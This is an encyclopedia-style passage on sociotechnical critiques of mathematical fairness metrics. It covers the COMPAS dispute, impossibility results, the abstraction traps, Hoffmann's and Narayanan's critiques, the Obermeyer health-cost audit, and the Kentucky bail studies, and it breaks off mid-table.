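# Sociotechnical critiques of mathematical fairness in AI ethics

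## Mathematical fairness and the community that built it

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated predictions about people treat them justly, especially whether people of different races and genders fare alike. The field took shape in the 2010s, mostly in computer science, as courts, lenders and employers began to rely on software that ranks people by a predicted outcome. Much of its research defines fairness as a mathematical condition on a model's inputs and outputs, usually a comparison of rates between groups. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, calls this method "formal algorithmic fairness", shortened here to formal fairness.

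Starting in 2018 and 2019, critics argued that mathematical fairness conditions leave out the institutions, histories and power relations that determine whether people get justice. Several were fairness researchers themselves. Their argument is hard to assess without knowing what the conditions are, what researchers proved about them and why they attracted so many different people.

### Scores, flags and three definitions

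A risk score uses recorded facts about a person to estimate how likely some outcome is for them, such as a missed court date, an unpaid loan or a disease. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) describe a general model in which each person has a list of features, such as age and number of earlier arrests. A scoring tool sorts people into bins by those features and gives everyone in a bin the same probability, so two people with identical features get the same score even if they go on to behave differently.

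Somebody else, such as a judge or a doctor, usually uses the score in making a decision. To turn the score into a label, someone picks a threshold and treats everyone above it as high risk. The tool then flags some people who never have the outcome (false positives) and does not flag some who do (false negatives).

Once a tool has inputs, outputs and countable errors, fairness can be treated as one more property to measure. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) gave an early version of this approach in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They imagined a university choosing applicants and sought the most useful selection rule that still treats similar applicants similarly. Their scheme depends on a measure of how similar two people are for the task at hand, which they described as hypothetical. Comparing groups requires only a record of each person's group, whether the tool flagged them and what happened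 next. Three such comparisons recur in the later debate.

*Demographic parity* holds when the tool flags the same share of every group. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) gives the example of an advertisement that reaches the same fraction of black and white internet users. The condition doesn't depend on whether the flags are correct, so a tool that predicted perfectly would violate it whenever the outcome was more common in one group than another.

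*Error-rate parity*, which many papers call equalized odds, holds when a tool has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for every group. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom it misses.

*Predictive parity* holds when, among the people flagged, the flag is correct equally often in every group, so that a "high risk" label means the same thing for everyone who receives it.

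A fairness metric measures how far a model departs from one of these conditions, for instance by the gap between two groups' false positive rates. Some metrics have roots in law. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), by the computer scientists Sorelle Friedler, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and three colleagues, formalized a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline that one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. The number of metrics has kept growing. Bian and You (2025) tabulate twenty in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* and note that most work for only one sensitive attribute at a time, such as race or gender but not both.

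### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool widely used in US courts, was biased against black defendants. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answered a questionnaire, and COMPAS turned their answers into scores from 1 to 10 that informed decisions about pretrial release. One of the story's examples compared Brisha Borden with Vernon Prater. According to ProPublica, Borden and a friend had taken a child's bike and scooter. Borden had four juvenile misdemeanours on record and scored 8, while Prater had two armed robberies and one attempted armed robbery on record and scored 3. Prater later committed grand theft, and Borden did not reoffend.

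ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* presents the statistical case. The reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to court records. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism and any score above 4 as a flag. COMPAS had flagged 45% of black defendants with no new arrest (805 of 1,795) and 23% of white defendants with no new arrest (349 of 1,488). It made the opposite error more often for white defendants, rating as low risk 48% of those who did have a new arrest, compared with 28% of the black defendants who did.

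Northpointe, the COMPAS vendor that now trades as equivant, replied in its *Response to ProPublica* that it "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. It argued that the scores were equally accurate for black and white defendants and that a flag meant the same thing for both. ProPublica's own tables largely support this. Among defendants whom COMPAS flagged, 63% of black defendants had a new arrest, compared with 59% of white defendants.

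Some critics objected that ProPublica had used too low a cut-off for flagging defendants. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) reran the comparison on the same data with those critics' preferred cut-off of 7 and still found the gap in error rates. So the two sides hardly disagreed about the numbers, but they used different fairness criteria. ProPublica applied error-rate parity, and Northpointe applied predictive parity.

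### Why both sides could be right

An invented example shows how a tool can pass one test and fail the other. The tool is used on two groups of 100 people. The base rate, meaning the share of a group that has the outcome, is 50% in Group A and 20% in Group B. The tool satisfies error-rate parity because, in both groups, it correctly flags 80% of the people who have the outcome and wrongly flags 20% of those who do not.

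| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 50 | 20 |
| People without it | 50 | 80 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 16 |
| All flags | 50 | 32 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 50% |

A flag is correct 80% of the time in Group A but only 50% of the time in Group B, even though the tool has the same 20% error rate in both groups. Group B has more people without the outcome, so that error rate produces more wrong flags, and fewer people with the outcome, so there are fewer correct ones.

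Now suppose the designers adjust the tool for Group B until 80% of its flags are correct there too, while it still catches 16 of the 20. It then wrongly flags only 4 of the 80 people without the outcome, a false positive rate of 5%. Predictive parity holds, but a person without the outcome is four times as likely to be flagged in Group A as in Group B. The COMPAS figures follow the same pattern. In Chouldechova's data, black defendants had a higher base rate of new arrests than white defendants (51% versus 39%) and a higher false positive rate.

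Chouldechova put the general relation into one line. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for the share of flags that are correct, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The equation comes from counting correct and wrong flags. The tool correctly flags a fraction (1 − FNR) of the people with the outcome and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of the people without it, and PPV determines the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones. If two groups have the same PPV but different p, and the tool makes at least some wrong flags, then their FPR, their FNR or both must differ. This constraint remains even if better engineering reduces the errors.

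Kleinberg and colleagues proved a companion result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people whose score is 30%, about 30% have the outcome, in each group separately.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have it get the same average score in both groups.

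Calibration is closely related to predictive parity, and the two balance conditions generalise error-rate parity. All three conditions can hold together only when the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Settling for approximate fairness does not help much, because even approximately meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem covers any procedure that assigns scores, so it limits a panel of human judges as well as software.

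Kleinberg and colleagues say they are not recommending any fairness condition, and Chouldechova does not tell courts which to prefer either. She does work out how unequal error rates would affect penalties under a simple policy in which defendants flagged as high risk receive the maximum penalty and others receive the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the groups equals the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties times the gap in false positive rates. If a flag added a year, ProPublica's gap of about 21 percentage points would mean that black defendants who would not reoffend received penalties roughly two and a half months longer, on average, than their white counterparts. The policy is hypothetical, but it shows that the choice of fairness definition has consequences for people.

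These results all depend on unequal base rates, which the mathematics takes as given. In the COMPAS data, the base rates are rates of new arrest, which depend on where and whom the police arrest as well as on what people do.

### From a workshop to FAccT

The first regular meeting for people working on these questions was a workshop called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, or FAT/ML. It ran for a day in Montreal in December 2014, alongside a large machine learning conference. The organisers' announcement, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, cites a White House report from that year warning that decisions informed by big data could discriminate unintentionally. One question for participants was "What are meaningful formal fairness properties?" In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models*, the blogger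 mathbabe (2014) described finding people from law, computer science and policy at the workshop, and recalled knowing of nobody else who cared about the subject in 2011.

By February 2018 the workshop and several like it had grown into a conference, FAT*, at New York University's law school. Benthall's *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* describes the asterisk as a wildcard, meaning that the conference would cover more than machine learning. FAccT (2018) announced 17 peer-reviewed papers, more than 450 attendees and two keynote speakers, one of them a law professor. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, in 2019. *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (hongsupshin, 2020) reports that the 2020 conference added separate tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities, and a session for critiques of the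 field. The conference took its present name, FAccT, immediately afterwards.

Formal fairness remained dominant at first, despite the mix of disciplines. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) classified the 224 papers and abstracts from 2018 to 2021. They found that 69% dealt with fairness. Most of those examined gaps in outcomes between groups, and few looked at whether the procedure was fair. They labelled about 61% of the papers and abstracts as science and engineering and 30% as humanities, social science or arts, though legal, social and ethical work was becoming more common. COMPAS had become a standard test bed, used in about one in six of the 75 papers that drew on an existing dataset. The conference has kept growing since. FAccT (2026) reports a record 985 submissions for its ninth meeting and 325 accepted papers, of which 115 are mainly about evaluation and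 40 mainly about "power and practice".

The movement included more than academics. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) describes a coalition that also included civil rights and consumer groups, journalists, progressive lawmakers and auditors, and suggests that each had its own reason to like the fairness frame. In his account, computer scientists got a clean technical problem, legal scholars got new puzzles under established anti-discrimination law, and journalists got a wrong that readers recognise at once. Civil rights groups gained new attention for old inequalities, while companies found talk of bias less threatening than demands for systemic reform. Narayanan, a former member of the community who co-wrote its best-known textbook, admits that he is generalising, and the essay includes no survey of motives. His description of computer scientists is,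 however, consistent with what Laufer and colleagues counted.

### A critique from inside

The critics' central term is "sociotechnical system", which means a technology together with the people, organisations and rules through which it has effects. The idea comes from science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how societies and technologies shape each other. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) give the example of a mobile phone, which looks self-contained but cannot make a call without satellites, network operators, regulators and standards bodies. Similarly, whether a defendant goes home, has to post bail or stays in jail depends on the judge and the court's rules as well as on a pretrial risk score. They argue that fairness is a property of this larger system, and they name five "traps" that researchers fall into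 when they look for it in the model alone.

They present their argument as a revival of an older one. They write that in the 1990s, STS scholars including Lucy Suchman and Phil Agre criticised the previous wave of AI research on similar grounds, arguing that computer science's culture and ways of producing knowledge thwarted the field's own social goals. Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* had appeared in 1987. Agre, who had been an AI researcher, subtitled his 1997 essay "Lessons learned in trying to reform AI".

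The 2019 critique came from people in a similar position. Two of its five authors, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, had helped turn the 80% guideline into a formula. Friedler had also co-chaired the programme committee of the first FAT* conference, and the bibliography dblp lists danah boyd, another of the five, as an editor of the 2019 proceedings in which the paper appeared. These authors would be hard to dismiss as outsiders who had not followed the mathematics. Others in the field had expressed doubts before them. Chouldechova had already written, in the paper with the equation, that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

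Selbst and colleagues call most individual contributions to the field "excellent on their own terms" but criticize its general method. Their examples of work that fixes one definition of fairness and applies it across settings include *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, which two of them, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, co-wrote.

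## Conceptual arguments: what fairness metrics leave out

Abstraction in computer science means treating a system as a black box, defined by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them. It lets programmers reuse the same code in a bank and a hospital. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness researchers have treated the model as the whole system and left out the court or employer that uses it. Because they see fairness as a property of the larger system, they regard calling a model fair by itself as a category error, or in their phrase an "abstraction error".

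### Five abstraction traps

The first of the paper's five traps, the *framing trap*, is the failure to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. A pretrial risk tool predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or, in some places, commit a crime before trial. But a judge makes the decision, and may defer to the score, ignore it or depart from it in biased ways. So a vendor's promise that certain thresholds will keep racial disparity below some figure holds only if judges follow the thresholds.

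The two-group example that explained the COMPAS dispute can also include a judge. The tool wrongly flags 20% of the people without the outcome in each group, so it satisfies the false-positive half of error-rate parity. Suppose the judge detains flagged defendants by default, but releases half of the wrongly flagged people in Group A and only a quarter of those in Group B. These numbers are illustrative.

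| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People without the outcome | 50 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged by the tool | 10 (20%) | 16 (20%) |
| Released by the judge anyway | 5 | 4 |
| Wrongly detained | 5 (10%) | 12 (15%) |

Wrongful detention is now 50% more common in Group B, although the tool has not changed. Conversely, a tool that wrongly flags 20% of one group and 10% of another fails the test, but if the judge releases half of the wrongly flagged people in the first group and none in the second, the court wrongly detains 10% of each group. Passing a fairness test is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a tool to lead to equal treatment by the court.

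The *portability trap* is the assumption that a solution built for one setting will work in another. Machine learning sorts problems by type, so the same classification method can predict who will reoffend, default on a loan or be a bad employee, and some researchers have built "fair" wrappers that fit around any classifier. Selbst and colleagues warn that a tool designed to predict good hires carries assumptions that may be wrong in a courtroom, and that even two court districts may have different fairness concerns. They cite the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of French lighting equipment and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villages might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity. The argument applies more strongly to general-purpose language models, which have no single setting. Anthis, Lum and colleagues argue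 in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) that nobody can make such a model fair across every population, use and sensitive attribute, and they recommend evaluating it in specific contexts.

The *formalism trap* is the belief that a formula can capture the full meaning of fairness. Part of the problem is that there is no purely mathematical way to choose between conflicting definitions, because which error matters more depends on the setting. When software screens résumés, a false negative ends a candidate's chances, while a false positive leads to an unnecessary interview. In a pretrial hearing, a false positive can put someone in jail.

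Fairness may not be the kind of thing a formula can express. It often depends on procedure. An employer breaks the law by firing someone because of race but not by firing the same person for poor work, though the outcome is identical. The 80% guideline that Friedler and Venkatasubramanian helped to formalise is only the first step of a legal argument. The employer can then answer that the selection test is job-related and necessary for the business, and the worker can reply that the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative. The formula covers the threshold but omits these later arguments. What counts as discrimination also varies with context and changes through politics, so writing one definition into code means taking a side.

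The *ripple effect trap* is the failure to anticipate how a tool changes the people around it. A judge who sees a score before every hearing may come to rely on it, or may resent a private company's influence on the court. Defendants may lie on a questionnaire that asks how many of their friends have been arrested. At sentencing, a score for dangerousness may push judges towards locking people up for public safety, which is only one of at least seven recognised reasons for punishment. A county might adopt a tool to reduce its jail population and, after an election, use it for the opposite purpose. Selbst and colleagues support these possibilities with earlier research on courts, hospitals and other workplaces, but they collect no data on how often these effects occur.

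The *solutionism trap* is the failure to consider that the best answer may involve no technology. A team that starts with a tool and keeps adding context to it never asks whether to build one. The paper therefore suggests checking the traps in reverse order. A team planning a pretrial tool would first ask whether prediction suits the goal of detaining fewer people, and compare the tool with policies that make prediction unnecessary, such as a presumption of release for people charged with nonviolent crimes. If a tool still looked worthwhile or the law required one, the team would run a pilot to see how judges respond. It would then give defence lawyers a way to contest scores, check the tool's assumptions against the local court, and decide which human decisions belong in the model.

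For that last step, the paper asks researchers only to include at least one social element along with the technical one. It concedes that modelling everyone and everything around a tool would destroy the benefits of abstraction. In the example above, adding the judge's release rates was enough to expose the gap.

### Limits inherited from antidiscrimination law

A team could follow all of this advice and still look for the wrong kind of injustice. Hoffmann (2019) argues in *Where fairness fails* that fairness research has copied three weaknesses of US antidiscrimination law that legal scholars had been criticising for decades.

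The first is the search for bad actors. In 1978 the legal scholar Alan Freeman argued that the US Supreme Court had reduced discrimination to the misconduct of identifiable people. Victims had to find a blameworthy perpetrator and connect that person to a specific harm, even where removing that one cause would not have changed their lives. Hoffmann sees the same pattern in the search for "bad data", "bad algorithms" and engineers with blind spots. Researchers who accept that bias can be unintentional often still describe it as something that "sneaks in" from outside, which suggests that it can be found and removed. This leaves little room for structural injustice, which is disadvantage produced by the normal working of institutions rather than by one biased person or rule.

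The second weakness is considering only one kind of disadvantage at a time. Kimberlé Crenshaw, the legal scholar who introduced the term "intersectionality", showed in 1989 how this led Black women to lose discrimination suits against their employers. Courts compared them with Black men when the claim was about race and with white women when it was about sex. Each comparison group had an advantage that Black women lacked, so courts could miss discrimination specific to Black women.

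A natural technical response is to check more groups. In 2017, Michael Kearns and three colleagues proposed a method for certifying fairness across exponentially many combinations of attributes. Hoffmann calls this an improvement but denies that it is intersectional in Crenshaw's sense. The method takes categories such as race and sex as given and looks for combinations that fare badly. Crenshaw's claim was that the courts' way of sorting people had created the vulnerability, so an intersectional analysis has to explain how institutions produce categories and rank them. It also has to examine advantage, because a search for disadvantaged groups treats everyone else as the neutral standard without explaining how that standard came about.

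She makes a more practical objection to error-rate parity. Two people may be equally likely to receive a false flag, but the one with money and free time is better placed to contest it. Equal error rates can therefore harm some people more than others. This objection doesn't depend on any theory of social hierarchy, and researchers could test it by tracking errors through the appeals process.

The third weakness is a focus on a narrow set of goods. Antidiscrimination law mostly concerns rights, opportunities and resources, and so does most research on algorithms, which concentrates on areas such as jobs, credit and criminal sentences. Hoffmann thinks this focus misses harms to dignity. Her main example comes from Safiya Noble, who documented the explicit and degrading results that Google once returned for the search "black girls". The search engine was not allocating loans or jobs, so a parity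 test had nothing to compare. An institution can repay lost money and restore a right, but Hoffmann argues that apologies, small technical changes and even compensation "ring hollow" after an attack on someone's dignity.

Her argument works by analogy. The parallel between Freeman's perpetrators and "bad data" is close, but her claim that a focus on rights and resources "has not worked" for the most oppressed groups is weaker. She cites mass incarceration and growing racial wealth gaps, which show that injustice has persisted but not how much worse it would have been without the law. She limits her discussion to the United States and says she is not offering "some fatal diagnosis". She calls for more attention to institutions and to the production of advantage, but gives no procedure for deciding whether a particular system is acceptable.

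### A bandage for a bandage

Narayanan restated the critique in a 2025 essay, after years of work on fairness metrics. Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli published it in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, alongside the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell's chapter "Can We Make Algorithms Fair?" Narayanan asks whether, if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, it would be just to jail people for crimes they might commit. Comparing groups cannot answer this question, because the objection concerns what the state owes to every defendant.

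Narayanan's main example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as he knows, none has let independent auditors check whether the products predict job performance. When journalists tested one video-interview tool, Retorio, it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face. He has called such products elaborate random number generators. An actual random number generator would do well in many bias audits. If it flagged 20% of applicants at random, it would on average flag 20% of the suitable and 20% of the unsuitable applicants in every group, which satisfies demographic parity and error-rate parity.

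He suggests that employers buy these tools partly because they don't know how to identify good workers and would rather not face that. The software covers up a broken hiring process, and the fairness audit covers up problems with the software, which makes the audit "a bandage for a bandage". He adds that employers mostly use the tools for low-paid jobs such as retail and call-centre work, and rarely to hire the engineers who build them. A metric computed within one system cannot detect this difference in which jobs the tools are used for.

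Narayanan proposes studying "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning the whole organisation that makes decisions with software, together with the people it decides about and the society around them. A traditional bureaucracy works out its values while it makes policy, often without stating them, and its front-line staff use discretion when a case doesn't fit the rules. When software optimises for a goal, someone has to specify it in advance. If officials don't, programmers may, perhaps by choosing whatever is easiest to compute. Narayanan says that algorithms for allocating donated organs have prioritised total benefit over other values, such as who deserves a transplant, with little public debate.

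He still supports quantitative work, and wants more measurement of things that fairness research has mostly neglected, such as the cost of human oversight and appeals. In one study he praises, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose it. That finding is relevant to where a court should set its threshold for detention, which comparisons of error rates don't settle.

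Narayanan also criticizes the structural critics. He thinks they engage less with the technical details of algorithms than the first fairness researchers did, which limits them to "somewhat blunt (albeit vitally important)" questions such as which systems should exist at all. Hoffmann's essay fits this description better than the traps paper, which at least explains what a modeller should add. Narayanan sees a large and neglected range of reforms between adjusting a model's weights and rejecting the model.

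### Metrics as diagnostics

Much of the technical literature still treats fairness in the way the critics describe, though some of it also considers procedure. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) examined 45 literature reviews on algorithmic fairness in software engineering. All 45 defined fairness by how a system distributes results, and 19 treated it as a formal property of the system. The same number also defined it by how decisions are made, including whether the process is impartial and respectful.

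Defenders of formal fairness can argue that every model leaves things out, and that a model of a court that included every judge, clerk and police officer would be useless. Selbst and colleagues accept this, so the disagreement is about which omissions matter for a particular claim. Leaving out the judge is harmless if the claim is only that a tool's scores are calibrated, but it is a serious mistake if the claim is that defendants will receive equal treatment.

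A second defence distinguishes between using a metric as a constraint and using it as a diagnostic. Engineers who use it as a constraint adjust the model until the gap between groups closes, and then declare the model fair. When the metric is used as a diagnostic, a gap is a reason to investigate. In their textbook, Narayanan and his co-authors accept only the diagnostic use. The judge example supports them, because the problem showed up in a comparison of false positive rates (10% against 15%), calculated on the court's decisions instead of the tool's flags. The framing trap is therefore an argument about where to measure, and gives no reason to stop measuring. This defence doesn't help with Hoffmann's example of demeaning search results, where it is unclear which rates to compare.

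### Widening the set of reforms

A tool can also satisfy a fairness metric perfectly and leave an injustice in place. Green argues this by imagining a risk tool that is never wrong. In the two-group example, it would flag exactly the 50 people in Group A and the 20 in Group B who have the outcome, satisfying both error-rate parity and predictive parity. If judges jailed everyone it flagged, they would still detain two and a half times as many people from Group A as from Group B. Green attributes the higher risk among Black defendants in the United States to conditions that past and present discrimination created, not just to policing patterns. On that view, jailing people based on even an error-free tool would punish them for the effects of earlier injustice.

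Green's alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", borrows from philosophers and legal scholars who judge equality by social conditions as well as by the rules of a single decision. Reformers first ask whether the difference between groups reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If the answer to both questions is no, Green recommends the ordinary formal methods. Otherwise, reformers look for changes that would reduce the difference or the harm, and only then ask whether an algorithm could help.

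For pretrial detention, the approach offers more options than release or jail. Better access to education, welfare and housing could reduce the difference in risk. Courts could lower the stakes by detaining fewer people and responding to high risk with support. Green cites places that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies without an increase in reoffending. Algorithms might help with tasks such as clearing old criminal records.

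The impossibility result still holds mathematically, although Green describes this as an escape from it. If base rates differ and a judge has to rule on a defendant now, someone still has to decide which kinds of error to tolerate. The reforms can make base rates more equal over time and each error less damaging. Green admits that the method "does not provide a precise roadmap for reform", and people who disagree about what counts as a hierarchy will answer his questions differently.

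Other researchers have tried to make structural injustice itself measurable. Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, propose examining features of places and institutions as well as traits of individuals. They count a feature as a "social determinant" if it describes a setting that many people share and varies largely because of social forces such as public investment. If the feature is an average over people, the boundaries used must also not have been drawn according to the trait being averaged. School funding per pupil qualifies, but a zip code does not, because it is only a label and not something a government can improve.

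Their data show that people in the same demographic category can differ widely. In California, the median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. In one US healthcare system, white women in poorer areas had their first breast cancer screening several years later than white women in richer areas, although the same guideline applied to both. A fairness test based on race and sex would treat the women in each comparison as one group and miss these differences. But the income figures don't show how much the area itself affects income, because people with low incomes also tend to move to cheaper places.

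Tang and colleagues also prove a theorem about college admissions. In their model, applicants come from a rich or a poor region, minority applicants are more concentrated in the poor region, and a selective college reserves places for them. Majority applicants from the poor region then compete with richer applicants for fewer open places, and may need a higher score than minority applicants from the rich region. This harm becomes harder to avoid as the quota grows and, surprisingly, as the gap between the regions narrows. The result assumes that race has no effect on academic preparation among applicants from the same region. This simplifies the mathematics but excludes discrimination within a school, which would strengthen the case for a quota.

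Their suggested metric, "Social Determinant Parity", compares outcomes across levels of neighbourhood deprivation or access to services. It addresses part of Hoffmann's complaint about fixed demographic categories, and it points to conditions that a government could change. But it still compares outcomes between groups. If someone applied it only to a tool's predictions, a judge's overrides could undo the parity as easily as they undo error-rate parity.

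### What argument alone can settle

One possible pattern of overrides is enough to refute the claim that a fair tool guarantees a fair court, and the invented judge is an example of one. An invented example can't show how real judges behave, whether their overrides widen or narrow the gap between groups, or whether the court would be fairer without the tool. Answering those questions requires court records, such as the ones researchers have studied in Kentucky.

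Many scholars assert or imply that fairness work delays deeper reform, which is also a claim about cause and effect. Narayanan is sympathetic to this claim but says it is hard to test. He notes that vendors have gained good publicity from bias audits while avoiding scrutiny of whether their products work, but he is unsure whether the push for fairness in such areas makes injustice worse or merely fails to reduce it.

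## What studies of hospitals, courts and colleges found

### Health costs as a proxy for illness

Many US health systems use software to choose which patients with complex needs to enrol in programmes that give them extra attention. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (*Science*, October 2019), Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues audited one of the largest commercial tools of this kind. Outsiders can seldom inspect a proprietary product, but this team had the tool's inputs and scores as well as the patients' health records, so they could identify the mechanism behind a disparity. In a commentary in the same issue, *Assessing risk, automating racism*, Ruha Benjamin, a professor of African American studies at Princeton, stressed how unusual this was.

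The audit covered 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at one academic hospital. The tool did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the hospital used that prediction as a proxy for need. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with equal scores, the Black patients were sicker. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

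The gap arose because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A tool that predicted spending accurately would reproduce that difference. It could also pass a fairness test, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. The auditors found the disparity by making the same kind of comparison between groups, but with illness as the outcome instead of spending. A fairness metric can therefore miss a serious disparity if it uses the outcome the vendor chose.

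Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same data to predict different outcomes, or labels. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14% were Black when the label was cost and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the vendor on a label that combined health and cost. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same score, and in a national dataset the new label reduced that gap by 84%.

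### Benjamin and the New Jim Code

Benjamin welcomed the audit but objected to some of its language. She argued that saying Black patients "cost less" hides the people and institutions that decided to spend less on them, and she preferred to say that they are "valued less". Similarly, she thought that doctors who speak of Black patients' lack of trust overlook the medical industry's failure to be trustworthy.

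Benjamin links past and present discrimination through a thought experiment about Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman who went to Johns Hopkins Hospital with cancer symptoms in 1951. In Benjamin's version, the hospital uses a cost-based risk tool, which underestimates Lacks's needs because hospitals have spent little on patients like her. The staff discharge her, the cancer advances and she dies. The real Lacks also died, after the hospital admitted her to a segregated ward. Benjamin argues that segregated hospitals and unequal insurance produced the kind of records that later software learns from, so past discrimination contributes to new discrimination.

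Her name for the result is the "New Jim Code", after Jim Crow, the system of laws and customs that enforced racial segregation in the United States. It refers to automated systems that hide, speed up and deepen discrimination while they appear neutral. Her 2019 book *Race After Technology* describes four forms:

- *Engineered inequity*: designers build a ranking of people into the product, as when software judged an online beauty contest and chose almost entirely white winners.
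- *Default discrimination*: designers ignore social divisions, and the system reproduces them. Predictive policing trained on past arrests is an example.
- *Coded exposure*: technology makes some people too visible or not visible enough. Cameras have failed to register dark skin, while surveillance falls heavily on Black neighbourhoods.
- *Technological benevolence*: a product that its makers present as a remedy extends the harm. Electronic ankle monitors get people out of jail but bring surveillance into their homes.

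The cost-based tool fits the second form best. Benjamin attributes its bias to designers and buyers who did not think carefully about systemic racism, and doesn't suggest anyone intended it.

The audit supports Benjamin's claim that an apparently neutral design choice can carry past inequality into future care. It is also one of the best examples for defenders of technical repair, because changing the label would have brought many more sick Black patients into the programme without waiting for American medicine to change. Benjamin replies that the cause would remain. If institutions valued Black patients more, she writes, the original tool might have worked similarly for everyone. The new label has a related weakness. Doctors can record chronic conditions only in patients they see and diagnose, so someone with poor access to care may look healthy in the records.

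These positions are compatible, because a hospital can change the label this year and work to reduce unequal treatment over the next decade. They would conflict only if changing the label made that work less likely, which the audit did not examine.

Benjamin ends by demanding that researchers assess how institutions produce risk, as well as how much risk each individual carries. The audit already includes one measure of institutional behaviour, the $1,800 gap in the health system's spending on equally ill patients. A hospital could track this gap every year, whether or not it used a prediction tool.

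The audit is now seven years old, and its lesson about labels has become standard in the field. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services finalised a rule requiring hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in their patient care tools. Benjamin had warned against relying on rules alone. The Fair Housing Act has banned discrimination in housing since 1968, and Facebook's own policy prohibited advertisers from excluding people by race, yet in 2017 reporters found that the company still took only minutes to approve housing advertisements that excluded African Americans.

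Narayanan writes that when the problem really is a discriminatory algorithm, companies and governments have generally been willing to fix it under public pressure. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener with a gender bias, for example, and British police changed a risk tool that had raised concerns about its effect on people from poorer neighbourhoods. He thinks only a small number of cases are like this, and he blames most of the others on broken institutions, missing rights of appeal or political disagreements that no label can settle.

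### Bail decisions in simulation and in practice

When a hospital selects patients automatically by score, there is little room for anyone to intervene. In bail cases, however, a judge sees the score and makes the decision, and two well-known studies of these cases seem to disagree.

The optimistic study is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, who also co-wrote the impossibility theorem, and four colleagues. They trained an algorithm on bail cases from New York City and simulated a policy in which its predictions decided who stayed in jail. In the main simulation, "crime" meant a missed court date, because New York judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The policy could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without changing the jailing rate, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. It could achieve either result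 while also reducing racial disparities.

Such a simulation has to deal with missing data, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The team addressed this by using differences between judges. Courts assigned cases roughly at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could start with the people whom lenient judges had released, have the algorithm pick the riskiest of them to detain, and compare the results with those of stricter judges who had detained as many.

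In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson used more than a million Kentucky cases to study what happened after a 2011 law made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose slightly.

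Release increased more for white defendants than for Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient in response to the scores than judges in more racially mixed urban areas did, not because the score was more biased than the judges. Narayanan quotes Stevenson as finding that white and Black defendants within the same county saw similar increases in release.

An invented example shows how equal treatment within each county can produce unequal results across a state. Judges in a rural county and an urban county each release half of their defendants at first. After they receive the scores, the rural judges release 70% and the urban judges 54%, whatever the defendant's race.

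| | Rural county | Urban county | Both counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants released before | 45 of 90 | 25 of 50 | 70 of 140 (50%) |
| White defendants released after | 63 of 90 | 27 of 50 | 90 of 140 (64%) |
| Black defendants released before | 5 of 10 | 25 of 50 | 30 of 60 (50%) |
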